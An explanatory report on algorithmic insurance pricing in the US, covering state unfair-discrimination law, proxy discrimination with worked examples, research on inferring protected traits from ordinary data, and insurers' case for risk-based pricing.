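# Algorithmic insurance underwriting and the limits of proxy discrimination rules

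## How insurers price risk and what US law calls unfair discrimination

Algorithmic underwriting is the use of statistical models to decide whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. Insurers use similar models to set prices. US law forbids insurers to base some of these decisions on protected traits such as race, and an insurer can comply by leaving the trait out of its model. But many facts that insurers may lawfully use, such as an address, an occupation or a credit history, correlate with race or sex. A model that combines enough of these facts can recover part of the information that the law was meant to exclude. Regulators, legal scholars and actuaries (the specialists who calculate insurance prices) disagree about how the law should respond. Some would leave prices alone as long as they track risk. Others would ban particular data, test the results for racial gaps, supervise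 the modelling or correct the price itself.

Much of the disagreement stems from how insurers normally set prices and from the phrase "unfair discrimination", whose meaning in insurance law is not obvious to newcomers.

### Expected loss, pooling and adverse selection

An insurer takes a premium now in return for a promise to pay for a loss that may never come. It cannot tell which of its customers will have an accident, but across many thousands of them the total is fairly predictable, and the premiums of those who have no accident pay the claims of those who do. This is pooling. The starting point for the price is the expected loss:

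expected loss = expected number of claims × average cost of a claim

The insurer then adds its expenses and a profit margin.

Suppose that 5% of drivers in one group and 10% in another make a claim each year, and that a claim costs $6,000 on average. The expected losses are $300 and $600 per driver. An insurer with 100 drivers from each group could cover its claims by charging everyone $450, but each low-risk driver would then pay $150 more than their expected cost. If half of the low-risk drivers leave, the remaining 150 drivers cost $500 each on average, so the insurer has to raise its price, which gives more low-risk drivers a reason to leave. Economists call this adverse selection. A competitor that can tell the two groups apart speeds it up by offering the low-risk group $300.

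The severity of the problem depends on the kind of insurance. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, expect it to be especially severe in life insurance, where buyers know their own age and health, nobody has to buy, and a person can hold several policies at once. Auto insurance is mandatory for most drivers, which limits how many can leave the market altogether. The same article gives a second reason for letting insurers charge by risk. Charging careful people less encourages people to take care, and a flat price weakens that incentive (the problem of moral hazard).

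Insurers sort people at two points, underwriting and rating. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure someone and on what terms, as when a life insurer declines an applicant with advanced heart disease. Rating means calculating the price from rating factors, which are facts about the applicant or the insured property. Some laws cover only one of these steps. Avraham and colleagues cite an Ohio statute that bars property insurers from considering race when they issue or renew a policy, and a Utah statute that bars them from considering it when they set rates.

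### From rating tables to machine learning

The oldest rating method is a table in which the insurer divides its customers into cells by, say, age band, territory and use of the car, and averages past claims in each cell. As factors are added, many cells soon have too little data. Ten factors with five levels each make almost ten million cells, which is more than the number of customers most insurers have. Generalised linear models (GLMs) avoid this problem by estimating a separate effect for each factor and combining the effects, usually by multiplication. ORCAA's *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), a study of insurers' filings in Illinois, describes prices built this way from factors for age, credit and zip code. With a base price of $500, a factor of 1.5 for age and a factor of 1.2 for credit, the driver pays $900.

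Insurers typically use one GLM to predict how many claims a customer will make and another to predict what each claim will cost. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) compared such a pair with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. The paper found that XGBoost was more accurate but made disparities between men and women larger. In a GLM, an analyst chooses the factors and any interactions between them, and can read off the effect of each. XGBoost finds interactions that nobody specified, so a zip code might raise the price only for young renters with a gap in their insurance history.

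Insurers' data has changed along with their methods, and they now buy external consumer data, which comes from outside the traditional application. *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* (Gaffney, 2023) reports a survey in which state regulators asked life insurers about credit-based insurance scores, public records, driving behaviour, biometrics, online media and other types of data. For pricing and underwriting, the companies relied most on medical data, but they also made heavy use of demographics, driving behaviour and credit-based scores. LexisNexis, Milliman and TransUnion were among their most common outside suppliers, and outside firms had built 54% of their pricing and underwriting models.

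That survey was one of four by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators coordinate. The four surveys are the best public evidence on how many US insurers use machine learning, though their headline percentages include companies that are only planning to use it or exploring it.

| Line of insurance | Survey year | Insurers responding | Use, plan to use or explore | GLMs counted? | In rating or pricing | In underwriting |
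|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 2021 | 193 | 88% | No | 40% | 31% |
| Homeowners | 2023 | 194 | 70% | No | 46% | 62% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes | – | – |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes | 63% (with plan design) | Not a category |

The overall percentages come from the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, last updated in April 2026, and the breakdown by function comes from Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*. The two sources differ on health insurers, for which Cole and colleagues give 84%. In the original memo, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Humphreys (2025) counts 86 of 93 companies, or 92%. The table omits the life insurers' breakdown because the published numbers do not add up. Cole and colleagues list 121 life insurers under underwriting alone but only 94 with any use or plans.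 Gaffney's slides instead give the share of life insurers' working models that serve each purpose, which is 34% for underwriting and 18% for pricing.

These figures don't support a ranking of the lines, because the auto and homeowners surveys excluded GLMs and the other two included them. A life insurer with nothing newer than a GLM therefore counts as a user, while an auto insurer with the same model does not. The auto answers are also five years old. Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who presented the health results, acknowledged that the gap between surveys skews the comparison, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*. Many health insurers were looking into machine learning for pricing, but none had yet put a model into production to calculate rating factors. Life insurers had gone further, with nearly half of their pricing and underwriting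 models making the decision automatically.

### State regulators and the three-part rate standard

Insurance in the United States is regulated mostly by the states. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a state's insurance law prevails over a conflicting federal law unless the federal law expressly applies to insurance. Congress has made exceptions, mainly in health insurance, and courts have disagreed about how far federal housing law applies to homeowners' policies. Otherwise, an insurer that sells in every state and the District of Columbia answers to fifty-one regulators.

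Most states apply the same basic test to property and auto insurance rates, which may not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. For example, *Standards for rates*, section 10-4-403 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, defines a rate as excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high long-run profit, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the service. A rate is inadequate if it is clearly too low to sustain projected losses and expenses, or if its continued use would tend to create a monopoly. The first rule protects customers from overcharging, and the second protects them from an insurer that cannot pay their claims.

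Unfair discrimination, in the third part, exists where "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses", after an allowance for practical limitations. Roughly, for any two customers A and B,

price of A − price of B ≈ expected cost of A − expected cost of B

where cost means losses plus expenses. The statute asks for "reasonable accuracy", not an exact match. It also lets insurers group customers by any difference that has a demonstrable probable effect on losses or expenses, and nothing in that sentence requires the difference to cause the losses.

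Under this definition, an insurer discriminates unfairly when differences in its prices do not match differences in its costs, so charging two people the same price can be unfair. Employment and housing law, by contrast, usually treat discrimination as treating people differently on forbidden grounds. The insurance definition does not mention race or any other trait, and a factor that predicts losses well easily satisfies it. Bans on particular traits must come from other rules. Section 10-4-403 refers to a separate list of unfair practices, and in 2021 Colorado's legislature added a broader definition of unfair discrimination for external consumer data and the models that use it.

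### Which traits the states ban

Many insurance lawyers long assumed that every state forbids insurers to use race. To check this, Avraham and colleagues collected the law as it stood in 2012 for nine traits and five lines of insurance in all fifty-one jurisdictions. They scored each of the 2,295 combinations from −1 (a statute permits the use of the trait) to 4 (a statute bans it from rate-setting). They then looked for court and agency decisions that altered the statutes' meaning, and changed only 16 scores as a result.

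Only twelve states banned insurers from using race in all five lines. More than half of the jurisdictions had no such ban in life, health or disability insurance, twenty-three had none in auto insurance, and seventeen had none in property and casualty insurance, which includes homeowners' policies. Many of these jurisdictions did limit the use of race in some way. Arkansas, for example, forbade insurers to refuse coverage "solely because of" race, which seems to allow an insurer to consider race if accurate data support doing so. Because insurers may find such conditions easy to meet, the authors treat the difference between an outright ban and anything less as the important one.

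Even so, Avraham and colleagues rarely, if ever, heard of insurers in those states openly pricing individual policies by race, and they suggest that social norms may prevent it there, as statutes do elsewhere. But a norm against asking about race does little to stop a model from inferring it.

Rules on other traits were looser still. Nine states banned gender in auto insurance and nine banned age. Two, Massachusetts and Mississippi, banned location in property and casualty insurance. In life insurance, every jurisdiction except Montana expressly allowed gender, partly because of a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that an employer's retirement plan could not pay women less per month because women live longer. States worried that the principle might spread to private life insurance, so they authorised mortality tables that blend the sexes, and in doing so confirmed that separate tables were also lawful.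 In a later article, *Towards A Universal Framework For Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz argue that much of the variation depends on how well the trait predicts losses, how much adverse selection a ban would cause, and how illicit people consider its use.

A ban on using certain information can apply to only one line of insurance. For example, a 2008 federal statute bars the use of genetic information in health insurance but not in life, disability or long-term care insurance. In a fifty-state survey, Anderson, Lewis and Prince found that only several states regulate its use in those other lines.

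Since 2012 most of the movement has been in auto insurance, and it has gone towards longer lists.

- New York restricted occupation and education as factors in late 2017, and Michigan's legislators voted in May 2019 to bar six non-driving factors, according to The Zebra's *Car insurance rating factors by state*.
- California banned gender in 2019. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Women Pay More Than Men for Auto Insurance* (2019) quotes the official behind the change, who had found that some of the state's insurers charged women more than similar men and others charged them less.
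- California, Hawaii and Massachusetts bar credit information from auto rates, as the Consumer Federation of America's *The Credit Score Penalty in Auto Insurance Premiums* (2023) notes in urging other states to follow.
- Alaska allows credit scoring in personal insurance but forbids insurers to include income, race, gender or zip code among its factors, according to the NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting*.

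The current dispute is over auto insurers' use of marital status. Proposition 103, which California voters passed, requires auto insurers to rely mainly on driving record, annual mileage and years of experience, but lets the insurance commissioner approve other factors substantially related to risk. Marital status has been an approved factor since 1996. A divided court upheld its use in July 2026 (Rosanes, *Court upholds marital status as valid auto rating factor in California*, 2026). By mid-September the commissioner, Ricardo Lara, had proposed to prohibit it anyway (Insurance Journal, *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates*, 2026). Many other states still permit it (InsuranceNewsNet, *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?*, 2026). Legislators elsewhere have tried to remove several factors at once. A 2026 Florida Senate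 bill, for example, listed sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, postal zone and credit score.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxy discrimination

A ban on using a trait most clearly forbids disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of that trait. Until April 1982, Louisiana required life insurers to use separate published rates for Black and white customers. Black policyholders later sued over higher premiums in *Guidry v. Pellerin*, but a federal court ruled for the insurer in 2005. The civil rights statute they relied on requires proof of intentional discrimination, and the court accepted that the price gap reflected a difference in mortality. Avraham and colleagues could not tell from the opinion whether the insurer had asked about race or used proxies for it. They add that knowingly sorting people by race through proxies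 is equivalent to asking about race. According to the American Academy of Actuaries (2022), many states also forbid insurers from intentionally using proxies for protected traits.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. In the areas of law that recognise it, the party using the rule can usually defend it by showing a good enough reason. Credit scoring is the standard insurance example. The Consumer Federation of America objects that credit history correlates with race and income, so higher premiums for poor credit fall more heavily on people of colour. A homeowners' insurance customer brought a disparate impact claim over credit scoring in *Ojo v. Farmers*. The Texas Supreme Court concluded in 2011 that Texas law allowed credit scoring even with a racially disparate impact, provided the insurer did not treat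 people differently because of race.

Proxy discrimination is the narrower case of disparate impact in which a neutral factor is useful to the insurer because it correlates with a protected trait. Suppose a state bans the use of gender in pricing auto insurance, and men there have more costly accidents. An insurer's model charges roofers more than nurses because roofers make more claims. If roofers drive long distances between jobs with heavy loads, occupation is informative about driving risk. But if male roofers have no more accidents than male nurses, and female roofers no more than female nurses, occupation predicts claims only because most roofers are men and most nurses are women. The insurer is then charging for gender, perhaps without knowing it. *Towards a Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law* (Schwarcz 2020) treats unintentional cases as one of the reasons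 to worry about disparate impact in insurance. Scholars and regulators disagree about what counts as proxy discrimination.

An actuarially sound price can still charge a protected group more on average, even without a proxy of this sort. Suppose expected losses are $400 per household in one district and $600 in another, entirely because of the age of the wiring, and an insurer charges each household its expected loss. Two ethnic groups of equal size live in the city, with 80% of the first group in the expensive district and 80% of the second in the cheap one. The first group then pays $560 on average and the second $440, although neighbours in identical houses pay the same whatever their ethnicity. The American Academy of Actuaries told Colorado's regulator that prices may differ between protected groups even when insurers use neither the trait nor a proxy, and that these differences are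 not necessarily unfair if expected costs differ too. The $120 gap is lawful under the traditional standard in section 10-4-403. A flat price of $500 for both districts would be easier to challenge because it ignores the difference in expected losses.

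## How a model recovers a banned trait from permitted data

In the wiring example, ethnicity added nothing to what the insurer already knew about expected losses, so leaving it out of the data would not reduce accuracy or change prices. But some banned traits still predict losses after the insurer has accounted for all the data it is allowed to use. Deleting such a trait removes useful information, and a model fitted to the remaining data will recover some of it.

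### The best-estimate price and the unaware price

Let Y be a customer's claims cost, X the facts that an insurer may use, and D the protected trait. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, compare two ways of predicting Y. The best-estimate price uses all the information:

m(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]

The most accurate price based on the permitted facts x and the trait d is the average cost of customers who share both. No other prediction from the same information has a smaller average squared error. But this price depends directly on d, so a ban on using the trait prohibits it.

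The unaware price leaves the trait out of the model:

m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

This is the average cost of all customers with facts x, whichever group they belong to. Those customers are a mixture of groups, so their average cost is a mixture too:

m(x) = Σ m(x, d) × P(d | x), summed over the possible values of d

The weight P(d | x) is the share of customers with facts x who have trait d. It is also the best estimate of a customer's trait from x alone, so using the weights means inferring the trait. When x changes, the price can change because expected costs within each group change or because the mix of groups changes. Lindholm and colleagues reserve the term proxy discrimination for the effect of this inference on prices, which is close to the definition that the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed.

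### A worked example

Suppose that an auto insurer's customers belong to two groups of equal size, A and B, and that the law bans the insurer from using group membership. The insurer knows whether each customer parks on the street (x = 1) or off it (x = 0). A customer who parks off the street costs the insurer $400 a year if in group A and $600 if in group B. Street parking itself adds $50 to the cost in either group. Half of the customers park on the street. Group B makes up 80% of these customers and 20% of those who park off the street.

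| | Cost, group A | Cost, group B | Share in group B | Unaware price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the street (x = 0) | $400 | $600 | 20% | $440 |
| On the street (x = 1) | $450 | $650 | 80% | $610 |

The last column follows from the formula:

m(0) = 0.8 × $400 + 0.2 × $600 = $440

m(1) = 0.2 × $450 + 0.8 × $650 = $610

The insurer can reach these prices without considering the groups. Among 100 customers who park on the street, 20 cost $450 each in claims and 80 cost $650 each. Their claims total $61,000, or $610 per customer, and the insurer only has to look up that average.

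Street parkers pay $170 more than everyone else. Parking itself accounts for $50 of that, and the other $120 comes from using parking to predict group membership. Street parkers are 60 percentage points more likely than other customers to belong to group B, whose members cost $200 more to insure, which adds 0.6 × $200 = $120 to the price.

For some customers, the price is far from their own expected cost. A member of group A who parks on the street costs $450 and pays $610, while a member of group B who parks off the street costs $600 and pays $440. The insurer's accounts don't reveal the problem, because the average price and the average cost are both $525. The problem is also hard to detect under the traditional standard for unfair discrimination, because the $170 difference in price exactly matches the difference in average cost between the two classes of customer that the insurer can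 see.

*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) gives a general method for splitting a permitted factor's effect on the price into a direct part, like the $50, and a proxy part, like the $120. The proxy part depends on how much the factor shifts the probability of belonging to a group and on how much the groups differ in expected cost. If either is zero, so is the proxy part. If parking revealed the group with certainty, every weight would be 0 or 1, the unaware price would equal the best-estimate price, and the ban would change nobody's premium. One proposed remedy, the discrimination-free price, replaces P(d | x) with weights that are the same for every customer.

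### What machine learning adds

None of this needs machine learning, since a rating table with two cells would produce the same $440 and $610. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst wrote about "redundant encodings", cases in which other data happen to encode membership in a protected class. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) illustrates the idea with a bank whose system predicts loan defaults from postcodes, although its training data contain nothing about skin colour. When one obvious factor carries most of the information about the protected trait, a regulator can ban that factor, but machine learning makes this much harder.

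A model can infer a banned trait by combining many weak signals. Suppose that 60% of group B and 40% of group A buy a certain product. Guessing a customer's group from whether they bought it is right 60% of the time. With 25 such products, each independent of the others within a group, choosing the group that most of the signals point to is right about 85% of the time. With 101 products, it is right about 98% of the time. Real purchases are correlated, so accuracy grows more slowly, but removing any one product still makes little difference.

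A model can also recover a trait from factors that reveal it only in combination. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on lending models, draws on an earlier distinction between simple proxies, which are single features linked to a protected trait, and complex proxies, which are sets of features jointly linked to it. Suppose an insurer's customers divide evenly into northern renters, northern owners, southern renters and southern owners. Group B makes up 80% of the northern renters and southern owners, but 20% of the northern owners and southern renters. Half of all renters and half of all northerners then belong to group B, so an analyst who checks each factor separately finds no link. If customers in one group cost $400 each and those in the other cost $600, and neither factor affects cost by itself, a GLM with one effect for district and one for renting prices everybody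 at $500. XGBoost can find the interaction without an analyst specifying it and set prices of $560 or $440.

Some newer inputs have no separate variables to remove. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, describes how insurers can turn text, photographs and sensor readings into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pricing model uses together. A single number in an embedding may have no identifiable meaning. In one study that Blier-Wong reviews, embeddings of street-view photographs improved predictions of how often customers would claim for sewer backup and water damage. The same photographs might contain hints about who lives on the street, and an analyst could not remove those hints by deleting a column.

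No one has to intend this inference, either, and an auditor who read the code would find no line that estimates anyone's race. Software usually fits a pricing model by reducing its errors on past claims. When the trait is missing, the unaware price is the prediction with the smallest average squared error, and the closer a model gets to that price, the more fully its prices reflect P(d | x). *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes machine-learning models as "effectively reconstructing the forbidden attribute through neutral features".

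### Experiments with purchases, driving and text

Researchers have measured how much ordinary data reveal about protected traits, though mostly outside insurance. Many report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the trait above a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The most informative experiments on external consumer data use Amazon purchases. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025), Berke, Pentland and colleagues studied 4,248 US customers who had shared their histories and answered a survey about themselves. They recorded whether each customer had bought from each of 1,619 product categories. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classification method, on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest. The AUC was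 about 0.9 for gender, 0.81 for identifying Black customers, 0.79 for white customers and 0.76 for Asian customers. Gender was easier to predict because the researchers had marked products sold specifically to men or women, but a random 15% of the categories was still enough for an AUC above 0.8.

Diabetes was much harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.61. But the survey had asked whether anyone in the household or sharing the account had the disease. Among customers who lived alone and didn't share their account, the AUC rose to 0.82. That figure is uncertain because only 61 of these customers had diabetes, and the test included only some of those 61.

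Some obvious products predicted health and habits, such as containers for used needles and, for smoking, ashtrays. Race, gender and age had few dominant predictors and many weak ones. Customers who bought pickles, for example, were more likely to be white and less likely to be Black. A plain logistic regression did almost as well as the support vector machine, which suggests that adding up weak signals mattered more here than finding interactions among them.

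Large language models can now make such inferences without first training on customers whose traits are known. In *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026) gave one the purchase histories from the same Amazon dataset, and it identified gender with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a group that a model finds with the share of its labels that are right.) The AUC was 0.82 for a recent pregnancy and 0.60 for diabetes, but the model predicted job loss and divorce no better than chance. A cheaper system, which has the language model interpret each common pattern of purchases instead of assessing each person, had an F1 score of 0.79 for gender. A major Japanese bank uses a version of this system for marketing, with profiles of tens of millions of customers.

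These studies extend earlier work. In 2013, Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook Likes of 58,000 people to predict gender with an AUC of 0.93 and cigarette use with an AUC of 0.73.

Driving data are closer to what auto insurers collect through telematics, which records how a customer drives. In *Sustainable Selection of Machine Learning Algorithm for Gender-bias Attenuated Prediction*, Orbay and Wikner (2025) classified drivers as men or women from anonymised driving data that contained no biometric or geographic information. Their method correctly classified 80% of the drivers held back for testing.

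*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested this kind of inference on text, using the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then used another language model to infer each user's traits from the rest. Its F1 score was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The model tended to follow stereotypes, classifying people who discussed technical topics as men and people with modern interests as young, so it misclassified half of the women and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. An insurer whose model made similar errors would charge some women as if they were men.

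### Experiments with medical data

Life insurers rely heavily on medical data. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict race from four vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation). They used data from 844 Black and 844 white intensive-care patients with similar ages, diagnoses and severity of illness. The two groups' readings differed very little, yet a tuned XGBoost model reached an AUC of 0.74, against 0.61 for logistic regression.

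XGBoost's advantage with the longer list of inputs probably came from logistic regression performing badly on that list, rather than from interactions that only XGBoost could find. When the researchers used only heart rate, breathing rate and pulse oximeter readings, logistic regression scored 0.73 and XGBoost 0.72. Much of the racial information seems to have come from the pulse oximeter, whose readings skin colour can affect.

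Models can infer race from images in which people cannot recognise it. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that models could infer patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, although clinicians could not. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports very high accuracy in inferring race from single heart scans. Most of the signal came from areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the images.

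### What accuracy at inferring a trait proves

An accuracy figure means little unless we know how well blind guessing would do. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), a language model guessed the race of people who had written online posts with 79% accuracy, the same score it would have got by answering "white" every time, because 79% of the writers were white. The model correctly identified almost all the white writers but did little better than chance with everyone else. How impressive the 80% accuracy in the driving experiment is also depends on the mix of men and women among the drivers.

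A feature that is only weakly associated with a trait overall can still reveal that trait with certainty for a few people. Sharma therefore tests a feature's most revealing value instead of its average association with the trait. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of customers, and one in twenty of its members subscribes to a magazine that nobody outside the minority reads. The correlation between subscribing and belonging to the minority is only about 0.21, yet every subscriber is a member.

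If a trait can be inferred accurately from a dataset, a model trained on that data could use the trait, but a particular model may not. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, examined this distinction using chest X-rays. They trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and then trained a small addition to predict race from the network's learned features. The AUC for predicting race was only 0.64, or 0.62 on images from a different source. Earlier work they review found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on general images, which suggests that the diagnostic networks made little use of race, if any.

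Inferring the trait may not improve a model's price estimates, even when the inputs reveal the trait almost perfectly. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a permitted factor has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected trait. That factor affects how widely claims vary around their average but not the average itself, which depends entirely on another permitted factor. The best-estimate and unaware prices are therefore identical. Abootalebi and colleagues applied their method to two sets of insurance claims and found detectable but weak proxy effects for gender.

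A factor that predicts group membership poorly can still change prices substantially if the groups' costs differ enough. Suppose group B makes up 45% of applicants without the factor and 55% of applicants with it. Guessing an applicant's group from the factor would be right only about 55% of the time. But if group B costs $2,000 more to insure than group A, the factor adds 0.1 × $2,000 = $200 to the price through inference alone.

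For the same reason, giving a model more data does not always make proxy discrimination worse. Extra data usually make the trait easier to infer, but they may also explain why the groups' costs differ. If group B in the parking example costs $200 more only because its members drive further, an insurer that adds mileage to its model no longer gains anything by inferring the group. Street parking would then raise the premium by only the $50 it really costs, though group B would still pay more on average because of its mileage.

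## The case that pricing by predicted risk is fair

When the model includes mileage, group B pays more only because its members drive further. Most insurers would call that price fair. They hold that customers with equal risks should pay equal prices, and that a factor which predicts losses needs no further justification, whatever else it correlates with. They think it would be unfair to charge low-risk people for other people's risk instead. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), two trade associations, make this case for US property and auto insurers.

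### Equal risks, equal prices

Unlike a shop, an insurer learns what a policy costs only after selling it. *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Risk-Based Pricing* (Klarkowski, 2025), a paper for NAMIC, argues that an insurance price therefore has to be a prediction, and that fairness means matching price to risk. Shapo (2021), a former director of the Illinois insurance department, argued in a letter to state legislators that the law requires insurers to treat like risks alike, and that a factor discriminates fairly if the insurer can justify it actuarially.

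Robert Gordon of APCIA gave regulators an example in slides that appear in the NAIC's *Special (EX) Committee on Race and Insurance Property/Casualty Workstream* (2024). A customer who pays $120 and one who pays $100 are each paying for their own expected losses, so the first is not paying $20 more for the same product. The same reasoning applies to the wiring example, in which one ethnic group paid $120 more on average than the other. An insurer could close that gap with a flat price, but households in the cheap district would then pay $100 more than they cost. It could instead give one group a $60 discount and the other a $60 surcharge, but then neighbours in identical houses would pay prices that differed by $120 because of their ethnicity. Gordon argues that this second kind of correction would itself be unfair discrimination, since it treats similar risks differently.

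Jimi Grande, a vice-president of NAMIC, objects that when legislators remove predictive factors, "safer drivers are forced to subsidize coverage for riskier drivers". Klarkowski points out that risk and wealth need not go together, so a poor household with a low risk can end up subsidizing a rich one with a high risk. On this view, the better remedy for a high premium is to reduce the risk, which in the wiring example would mean replacing the wiring.

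Applied strictly, the principle would allow insurers to price by race wherever race predicts losses, but its defenders don't ask for that. Shapo treats bans on particular traits as exceptions that legislators make for public policy reasons, and notes that state codes protect dozens of classes, including organ donors and people with certain kinds of bad credit. But he reads each exception as banning only the direct use of the trait.

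The position is hardest to defend consistently here. In the parking example, a $50 difference in risk between two members of group A became a $170 difference in price, because the model treated street parking as a sign of belonging to group B. Anyone who objects to low-risk people subsidising others has a reason to object to that price too. An insurer can answer that it charges for the risk it can lawfully see, and that better data would let it see more.

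### Better data instead of group averages

Suppose that 80% of 19-year-old drivers cost an insurer $500 a year and the other 20% cost $1,500. An insurer that knows only their age has to charge each of them $700. If driving data separate the careful majority from the careless minority, each careful driver saves $200. *Risk-Based Pricing Results in Competitive Markets*, from the insurance industry's information body, Triple-I, lists motor vehicle records among the data that make prices more accurate. Good data on individual behaviour can also make a proxy worthless, as mileage data did with street parking.

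Klarkowski also argues that measuring risk precisely makes insurance easier to get. An insurer that can measure a high risk can judge whether it can afford to cover it, and companies that want to grow will compete for high-risk customers. Critics fear that ever finer sorting will end in a "risk pool of one" with nobody to share the cost. Klarkowski replies that insurers will always need group averages because one person's past losses are too little evidence for a price.

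That reply is statistically sound, but it also implies a limit to what better data can do. Better data only moves a customer from a crude group to a finer one, whose other members still affect the price. The insurance a customer is offered also isn't necessarily affordable. The careless 19-year-olds in the example now face a premium of $1,500 instead of $700, and many people would think they deserve it, but it is harder to say that a family deserves a higher premium for living in an old house.

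### NCOIL's intent-based definition

Insurers accept that proxy discrimination is wrong, but define it by purpose. They prefer the definition in the *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), a model law drafted for states to adopt by the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of state legislators. It defines proxy discrimination as "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor for a factor based on race" (or on colour, creed, national origin or sexual orientation). The insurer must also act "for the purpose of discriminating against a consumer", to deny that person insurance or a better rate because of the trait. An insurer that does this discriminates unfairly even if it can justify the rate actuarially.

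NCOIL's definition grew out of a dispute with the NAIC. In 2020 NCOIL passed a resolution against part of an NAIC white paper on complex pricing models, which the Consumer Federation of America (2020) attributed to behind-the-scenes lobbying by insurers. That August the NAIC adopted AI principles under which companies should avoid proxy discrimination, but it did not define the term. NCOIL's special committee on race approved a definition by 7 votes to 3 on 5 March 2021, and the executive committee adopted it on 18 April.

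According to NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting Interim Committee Meeting Draft Minutes* (2021), the sponsors were Senator Neil Breslin of New York and Representative Matt Lehman of Indiana. Breslin argued partly from the dictionary definition of a proxy as someone with authority to act for another, saying that giving authority is a deliberate act. He added that disparate impact had, with certain exceptions, always been legal in insurance, and that legislators who found a factor socially unfair could ban it by name. Ken Cooley of California warned that vague rating laws invite litigation that could threaten insurers' capital. APCIA and NAMIC both supported the text, and APCIA's Frank O'Brien described it as existing law.

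The three votes against came from Edmond Jordan of Louisiana and two New York members, Kevin Cahill and Pam Hunter. Cahill thought proxy discrimination could occur without intent, especially with AI. Hunter said a definition that ignored the legacy of redlining (lenders' and insurers' avoidance of Black neighbourhoods) started in the wrong place. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, said regulators would now have to prove intent before acting against practices they could already stop.

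NCOIL re-adopted the act on 18 July 2026. NCOIL's *Executive Committee Draft Minutes* (2026) record a single voice vote, without objection, on a list of model laws and other items. Jordan and Hunter both attended, but a vote on the whole list is weak evidence that either had changed their mind.

The definition's list of traits omits gender, although NCOIL's chief executive told a legislator who asked about gender that the definition would cover a deliberate substitute for it. The act also presumes that markets are competitive, and in a competitive market a commissioner can reject a rate as unfairly discriminatory only if the insurer classifies risks by race, colour, creed or national origin. It is therefore unclear whether a commissioner could reject a rate in such a market for proxy discrimination.

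### Objections to judging prices by outcomes

The industry's broader objection is that a rule about outcomes would prohibit almost every rating factor. Erin Collins of NAMIC asked NCOIL's committee to suppose that women who shared one of her protected traits were especially likely to drive two-year-old cars. Insurers might then have to stop using a car's age to set prices, and her neighbour would subsidise the insurance on her newer car. Her insurer would also have to ask about the trait and store the answer, even if it did not want to know. She could not think of any factor that would pass such a test.

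This is a fair objection to a rule that demands equal outcomes, but a weaker one to disparate impact as US courts apply it, where an unequal effect is only the first step. The next steps, which Gordon lists in his own slides for the NAIC, are to ask whether the practice serves a valid business purpose and, if so, whether an equally effective alternative exists. Charging young drivers more, his best example, might well pass this test. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance* reports his argument that the higher prices fall disproportionately on Hispanic and Latino people in California, who make up nearly half of Californians aged 19 to 24. Age predicts accidents, so Gordon thinks insurers should remain free to use it.

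Collins's point about personal data is harder to answer, since nobody can measure a racial gap in prices without knowing or estimating customers' race.

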